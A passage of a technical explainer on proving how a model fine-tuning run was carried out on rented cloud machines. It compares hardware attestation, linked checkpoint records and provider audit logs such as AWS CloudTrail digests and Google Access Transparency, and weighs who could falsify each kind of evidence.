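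These measures help the client only if the image also prevents the company from logging in and from writing to the slot itself. On Google's plain A3 machine, the launcher could use RTMR[3] instead.

Galanou and colleagues' first use case is a software build, which resembles a training run because it has known inputs, known tools and an output file. Their system logs the source repository and version, hashes the finished program, signs the result and ties it to an AMD report. In their other use case, producing a report on request took about 12 milliseconds, so attestation adds almost no time. They ran the system on their own server, without a GPU.

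### A token for an hour, a run for a week

In Google Cloud's sample token, the issue and expiry times are 3,600 seconds apart. A relying party should stop accepting the token after it expires, but the verifier checked the evidence only once, when it issued the token. Hourly tokens from a seven-day run would record 168 separate checks and would not show that anyone monitored the machine between them.

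NVFlare's sample configuration sets tokens to expire after 100 seconds and then requires a new check. Frequent checks help organisations training a model together confirm that each machine is still acceptable, but even at shorter intervals they don't record what the machine did between checks.

The final token in the worked example can cover the week because the same program stays in protected memory from the first step to the last, so its run record can describe everything in between. The client needs to know that the container did not restart during the run, because a restarted program would have lost that memory. Google's token includes the restart policy, which is `Never` by default.

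A client that also wants regular tokens during the run should not require the newest system image. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, an image keeps its `LATEST` label for about a month, so a long run could fail the check because Google released an update. An image normally keeps the `STABLE` label for about six months.

### Linking interrupted sessions

According to Google Cloud's *Deploy workloads*, the limits on spot and flex-start machines described earlier also apply to Confidential Space, so a long run may be interrupted. Confidential Space has no persistent storage, so the company must keep the checkpoint elsewhere between sessions, where it could replace the file.

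The client can detect a replacement if each session's record contains the hashes of its input and output checkpoints:

| Session | Input checkpoint | Steps | Output checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `3f9a…`, the published weights | 1 to 2,000 | `81c2…` |
| 2 | `81c2…` | 2,001 to 3,100 | `d47e…` |
| 3 | `d47e…` | 3,101 to 4,875 | `0b6d…`, the delivered file |

Each output has to match the next input:

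output(*i*) = input(*i* + 1)

The client checks that the first input is the published model and the last output is the delivered checkpoint. It also checks that every session has a valid token for the approved container and that the data and settings agree.

On a spot machine, the program should request a token each time it saves a checkpoint, because an interruption may end the session before the program can request one at the end. If it saves every 30 minutes, an interruption loses at most about 30 minutes of training, and the next session resumes from the last attested checkpoint.

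The saved file has to contain more than the weights. Adam, the training algorithm described earlier, also keeps running averages that affect every later update. If the hash covered only the weights, the company could alter those averages between sessions. The hash should also cover the program's position in the dataset and the state of its random-number generator.

Linked records don't show how many times the company ran each session. It could run the second session ten times from the same checkpoint, with different random seeds, and present only the result it liked best, and every record in the chain would still be true. If this matters to the client, the program can fix the seed, or each session can be registered in a public log, called a transparency log, before it starts. *Atlas*, the framework for documenting how a model was made, already uses transparency logs to protect its records.

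### What researchers have built and measured

Chantasantitam and colleagues' system is closest to the worked example. It runs on Intel TDX with one H100, and its software hashes the inputs and outputs of each operation. For fine-tuning, these are the dataset, the starting model, the settings and the finished model. The system puts the hashes and the challenge into the TDX report and adds NVIDIA's attestation of the GPU.

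Its main technical contribution concerns datasets that are too large for memory. Training programs usually read records in random order, so hashing them one after another would give a different result each time. The researchers instead hash each record with its index and multiply the results modulo a 2,048-bit prime:

H = ∏ h(record ∥ index)

Because the system multiplies the record hashes together, the order in which the program reads the records does not affect the result. If one pass over the dataset gives H, three passes give H³, and a client that knows H and the number of passes can calculate the expected value. The system hashes each record as it is used, so the host cannot replace it between hashing and use.

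The cost depends on how much work the program does per record. Hashing takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds each time, compared with 311 milliseconds of computation per record for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 4 for preparing text. The table gives some of the measured times, with the increases recalculated relative to the ordinary time:

| Job | Without measurement | With measurement | Increase |
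| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data in memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
| Preparing text, data on disk | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report 38% for the last job because they divide by the longer time. Preparation needs to be done only once, since the company can reuse the attested result in later runs. Both columns were measured on confidential machines, so the difference between them excludes the slowdown from confidential mode itself.

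The researchers used a server whose host they configured themselves, not a rented machine. Google's A3 also combines TDX with an H100, so the design should carry over. But MRTD covers only Google's firmware on A3, so the client would have to check the boot registers too. The researchers' formal proof treats the GPU and the virtual machine as one unit, so it does not rule out the two-machine trick described earlier. They leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

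They also point out two limits of *Atlas*. It leaves GPU execution outside the trusted part of the system, and it hashes whole files, so someone could change a file after it is hashed but before it is used.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to testing a finished model. Its protected machine runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The client could compare that model hash with the one in the training record to check that the score belongs to the delivered checkpoint.

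Two other designs don't need a confidential GPU. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which is about training with formal privacy guarantees, a protected area on the CPU holds the model and makes every update. An ordinary GPU calculates the gradients, and the CPU recomputes a random sample of them to check the results. This would suit a provider that offers confidential CPUs but not confidential GPUs.

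*Training Witnesses* describes a system that does not use confidential hardware. At every update, the training program adds a signed entry to a log, with fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the data. The system then replays a random sample of updates to check that they follow the declared procedure. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

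Random replay is good at catching repeated cheating. If it were the only check, and the system replayed each update with probability *p*, then *k* forged updates would all go undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, 500 forged updates would all go undetected less than 1% of the time, but a single one would go undetected 99% of the time.

The practical version of *Training Witnesses* also assumes that the trainer can't forge the output of an obfuscated program running on its own computer. A confidential virtual machine could protect that program in place of obfuscation. Combining the two systems might be most useful for runs on several machines, which *Training Witnesses* has tested and Chantasantitam and colleagues have not. No system described here is known to have run on a rented confidential GPU.

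## How much more does this prove than the provider's ordinary logs?

Cloud providers log what customers do in their accounts, whether or not a machine is confidential. The client in the running example could ask for these logs instead of attestation or in addition to it. The logs record who created a machine and when, and sometimes which files it read. They do not show which software the machine ran, which is what attestation shows best.

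### What the logs record about a training run

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud automatically log management changes, such as creating a virtual machine. For most data operations, such as reading a file in storage, the customer has to turn logging on and may have to pay for it.

Suppose the company carries out the fine-tuning run from the previous section on an ordinary Google Cloud machine. At three seconds per step, the 4,875 steps take about four hours:

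| Time | Event | Does Google log it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | An employee creates the machine | Yes |
| 09:10 | The machine reads the dataset from storage | Only with data logging on |
| 09:15 | The company starts `train.py` | No |
| 13:20 | The machine writes the checkpoint to storage | Only with data logging on |
| 13:30 | An employee deletes the machine | Yes |

According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, an entry normally includes the caller's email address and IP address. The request to create a machine also specifies its type, zone, image and confidential-computing setting, so the client can look for those details in the entry. The image appears as a name, such as `ubuntu-2204-lts`, and the company can install anything after the machine starts.

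The company's training program will probably keep its own log of steps and losses, but that log is only the company's own claim about the run. Storing it with the provider does little to verify it. Google Cloud accepts backdated log entries, and a log store with default settings keeps those dated up to 30 days back, so the company could write a plausible log of a run that never took place.

The three clouds have similar defaults:

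| | AWS CloudTrail | Azure Activity Log | Google Cloud Audit Logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On by default | Management events | Management changes | Management changes by users and by Google's systems |
| Off by default | Storage reads and writes | Storage reads and writes | Storage reads and writes |
| Standard retention | 90 days | 90 days | 400 days for management changes, 30 days for data access |
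| Longer retention | In a "trail" that the customer sets up | Up to 12 years in a separate workspace | Up to 3,650 days for data access |
| Signature on the records | Yes, on a trail with validation turned on | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Azure keeps activity log entries for 90 days, and Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* notes that only the activity log stores who created a resource. If the client first asks about an Azure run four months after it began, and the company didn't export the log, the creation entry is gone. The free history described in AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* has the same 90-day limit.

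Even with data logging on, a missing entry doesn't prove that the machine didn't read a file. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that a customer can log a single storage bucket, or only the writes to it. The company could log the bucket with the approved dataset and read a forbidden one from elsewhere. Google Cloud creates no audit entries for files that anyone can access, so the company could hide a read by making the forbidden dataset public. The client needs to see the log, the logging settings, and the list of places the machine could read from.

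### Can the client verify a copy?

The company could edit an exported log before sending it. Azure, for example, lets customers download the activity log as a CSV file, which anyone can change in a text editor.

The client can avoid this problem by reading the log directly from the provider. On Google Cloud, the company can grant the client the read-only Logs Viewer role on the project, which covers management entries. Data-access entries usually require a second role, Private Logs Viewer. The client then relies on Google rather than the company for the log's contents. But this wouldn't help the client convince a court or one of its own customers a year later unless that court or customer could also see the log.

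AWS has a better answer, as AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains. Every hour, CloudTrail creates a digest file that contains a hash of each log file from the past hour, and signs it. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives the string that the signature covers, with the parts joined by line breaks:

end time ∥ location of the digest file ∥ SHA-256(digest file) ∥ previous signature

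The last part links each digest to the one before it. A thirty-day run produces a chain of 720 digests, and the company can't remove or replace one in the middle without breaking the chain. The digests can also show that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a given period, which is useful if the company says it did nothing then.

Amazon uses a different signing key for each region and supplies the public keys on request. The keys don't belong to the customer, so the client can presumably fetch them from its own AWS account. The client also needs the company to provide the signature on the newest digest, which is in the storage system's metadata and not in the file. Without that signature, the client can verify the chain only up to the next-to-last digest.

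AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* states that validation is on by default for trails that customers create in the web console. It is optional for trails created on the command line. A valid chain shows that nobody changed the log files after delivery, but not what the company excluded from the trail or did in another account.

### Logs of the provider's own staff

Google offers a separate log, Access Transparency, which according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* records what Google's staff do when they access customer data, with the time, the reason, and the employee's location and job category. The company has to turn it on for its whole organisation. Only Google's support staff can turn it off (Google Cloud's *Enabling Access Transparency*), which makes it harder for the company to pause the log during a run.

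Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists several kinds of access that leave no log entry. These include access that the law forbids Google to disclose and access by Google's standard automated systems, whose code must first pass review by several people.

Azure's Customer Lockbox lets the customer approve or deny a Microsoft engineer's request for access. Microsoft records requests about a customer's subscription in the activity log. Lockbox does not cover emergencies that require urgent action outside Microsoft's standard procedures. The feature is free, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), but it was off by default when Microsoft first previewed it for virtual machines (Petri's *Customer Lockbox Preview for Azure VMs*). The client should ask whether the company has turned it on.

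AWS says its staff can maintain a server only through a limited set of logged and audited commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS doesn't say in that statement that customers can see the logs.

All of these records cover staff who use the official route. A rogue employee would try to avoid it.

### Who could make each record false?

The company can't easily tamper with management log entries. AWS and Microsoft say customers can't change them, and Google says customers can't stop it from writing and storing them. But the company can leave data logging off, use a second account, or do something inside the machine that no provider logs. Attestation of a plain virtual machine has a similar weakness, which Confidential Space avoids if the container is sound.

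A thief with the company's credentials can do most of what the company can, and the log will record the thief's actions under the name of the employee whose credentials were stolen. AWS says a validated log can show that "particular user credentials performed specific API activity", which doesn't establish who used them. Attestation doesn't identify the person either, but if the thief started a different container, the token would contain a different hash and the client would notice.

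Attestation adds the most over ordinary logs when the threat is a rogue operator at the provider. On an ordinary virtual machine, an employee who controls the hypervisor could alter the training program in memory without touching anything the customer's logs cover. The client would then reach the wrong conclusion about the run even though every log entry was true. On a machine with SEV-SNP or TDX, the processor blocks that access, and substituting other firmware at launch would change the signed measurement. Google's G4 machine offers less protection because its vTPM runs in the hypervisor.

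The provider as a company writes the logs and, on AWS, holds the key that signs them, so it could invent a complete and consistent history. It can't sign with Intel's or AMD's keys, but it could release firmware with a hidden flaw and publish a matching reference value. A provider that also runs the verifier could issue a false token.

Attestation adds parties whom the client has to trust, because the chip makers could falsify it. Intel could certify a false key, and NVIDIA could sign a false reference value. A client who checks both the attestation and the provider's logs gets some protection from each party, since Intel can't write entries in Google's logs and a rogue Google employee doesn't have Intel's key.

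The table compares the logs of an ordinary Google machine with the records from the fine-tuning run in Confidential Space. It assumes that the client read the logs at Google and that data logging was on. "Company" includes anyone who has stolen the company's credentials, and "operator" means a rogue employee who controls the hypervisor.

| Claim | What the logs show | Who could mislead the client | What attestation shows | Who could mislead the client |
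| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Genuine CPU and GPU in confidential mode | The machine type and setting requested | Operator, Google | A genuine CPU in confidential mode; the driver reports the GPU's mode | Google, Intel, NVIDIA |
| 2. Known firmware | Nothing | Not applicable | Firmware that matches signed reference values | Google, Intel, NVIDIA |
| 3. Known operating system and GPU driver | The name of the image at creation | Company, by changing the software later; operator; Google | Google's locked-down image and a driver version | Google, Intel |
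| 4. Known training program and settings | Nothing beyond the company's own log | Company, operator, Google | The container's hash and arguments | Google, Intel; company, if the container has a flaw |
| 5. Known data and starting weights | The names of files the machine read | Company, by reading files and not using them; operator; Google | Hashes of the data and weights | As for claim 4 |
| 6. Whole run under these conditions | When each machine in the project existed | Company, by using another account; operator; Google | A linked record of each session | As for claim 4 |
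| 7. Checkpoint is the output of the run | The name of a file and the time of writing | Company, by writing a file made elsewhere; operator; Google | The checkpoint's hash | As for claim 4 |

### Using the two together

Attestation adds most for claims 2 and 4, which the logs barely cover. It also gives the client a signed file to show others. Of the three clouds, only AWS documents an equivalent for its logs, and nobody but Amazon vouches for those logs.

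Logs are better evidence than attestation of how long the machine ran. If the run record lists 4,875 steps at three seconds each, or about four hours of training, and the machine existed for only 40 minutes, the record is false. If the machine existed for 30 hours, the client can ask what it did during the other 26. Logs also show the order of events across services, including when the dataset arrived in storage, who changed the access rules, and when the checkpoint left the machine.

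The provider's logs also cover machines that produce no attestation. The company could attest one machine while training on another, or run a session ten times and present the best result. The attested records wouldn't reveal either, but both would leave machine-creation entries in the logs if the company used the same account.

Ordinary logs matter even more for large runs. A machine with eight GPUs generates the same kinds of management entries as a machine with one, so logs already cover clusters for which Azure and Google rent no confidential equivalent. Google also automatically logs when its systems add machines to a group or remove them as demand changes. These entries would show how many servers the company had and for how long, but not what the servers computed. That sets an upper limit on the amount of computation in that account.

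A client could combine the two kinds of record like this on Google Cloud:

1. Before the run, the company turns on data logging and Access Transparency, and sets a retention period long enough for any later dispute.
2. It gives the client, or an auditor, read access to the logs.
3. The client collects the token, the run record and the checkpoint, as in the previous section.
4. The client matches the attested machine to its creation entry.
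5. It compares the times. The machine should have read the dataset before the first step and written the checkpoint after the last one, and the log should contain one start for each session in the run record.
6. It looks for other GPU machines in the account and asks what they were for.

On Google's plain A3 machine, the instance hash in the TDX quote helps with the fourth step, because the client can look for the same instance in the log. Google's public registry lists the host's zone and the date Google last provisioned the host's attestation certificates, so the client can also check that the zones agree. Google supplies all of these values, including the hash that the processor signs. A match therefore shows that the company has presented the right log for the right machine, but it doesn't test Google's honesty.

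On AWS, the company could send its logs to storage it doesn't control. Several accounts can deliver log files to one storage bucket, so an auditor could presumably own that bucket and keep the signed digests there from the first hour.

The company may object to step 6, since a full account log could reveal its work for other customers. It could put the run in a separate project and share only that project's log. This would protect the other customers but hide any second machine in another project. An auditor bound by confidentiality could instead read the full log and report only whether they found anything inconsistent.

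### Does attestation make the client less dependent on the provider?

A serious objection to everything above is that attestation also depends on the provider, which builds the virtual firmware, certifies the vTPM's key on Azure and on Google's G4, and often runs the verifier. A client who doubts the provider's logs would seem to have just as much reason to doubt its attestation, which would then add expense but no independent evidence.

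The objection is partly right, but it fails where another company signs the evidence. On Google's A3 machine, the client can check the raw quote against Intel's certificates on its own computer, so Google has no role in deciding whether the signature is valid. The client then relies on Google for the firmware's reference value, but Google has committed itself by publishing its signed endorsements and the firmware file. If Google gave one customer a special firmware, the measurement would differ from the published ones, and Google would have to sign another endorsement for it, which would leave evidence.

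Using Intel's service as an outside verifier adds limited protection. Because the service relies on Google's own reference values, it would protect the client from a false verdict by Google's verifier, but not from bad firmware that Google had endorsed. CENSUS points out that the service also becomes another party to trust, and advises clients to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on the service's verdict alone.

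How much independence the client gains depends on the machine:

| Offering | Who signs the CPU-side evidence | Can outsiders check the provider's firmware? | Independence from the provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google A3, plain | Intel | They can inspect the file but not the source | Substantial, except for flaws in the firmware |
| Google A3, Confidential Space | Google or Intel signs the token | As above, plus Google's operating system image | Moderate, because Google builds the image that locks the company out |
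| Azure, H100 | AMD for the launch, Microsoft's paravisor for the boot | They cannot rebuild the paravisor | Limited to the launch measurement |
| Google G4 | Google's vTPM | Only a version number is available | None for the CPU side |
| AWS GPU instances | Amazon | The firmware registers contain constant values | None |

NVIDIA signs the GPU's own report on the Azure machine and on Google's plain machines, so the client has some independent evidence about the GPU even on the G4.

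On AWS, the attestation is no more independent than the logs. Amazon signs both, so a client who distrusts Amazon gains nothing from the second signature. The attestation is still more informative than the logs, because it can identify the code in a well-built image.

Azure is a harder case because the boot measurements depend on a paravisor that outsiders can't rebuild. An ordinary employee who controls the hypervisor can't change the measurements, but Microsoft as a company could by releasing a different paravisor and vouching for it.

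Hardware signatures can also be forged, whichever verifier checks them. Rezabek and colleagues note that researchers have extracted attestation keys from processors to which they had physical access. Someone with such a key could sign false reports that pass the normal checks until the chip maker revokes the key. Because the provider owns the servers, a signature from Intel or AMD can't rule out cheating by the provider or by an employee who can work on a server undisturbed.

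Attestation reduces the number of people who could deceive the client. Anyone who controls the hypervisor or the logging system could do so through ordinary logs, whereas doing so with a processor-signed report requires the ability to tamper with the hardware, sign firmware, or exploit a flaw in what the provider or chip maker has released. Attestation therefore helps protect the client against a rogue employee but adds little protection against the provider as a company.

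In the running example, the provider's logs are already evidence independent of the company, which has neither the provider's servers nor its signing keys. Attestation is therefore useful mainly because it can identify the program. If the company owned the servers, it would produce the ordinary logs itself and would have the physical access needed to attack the attestation keys.
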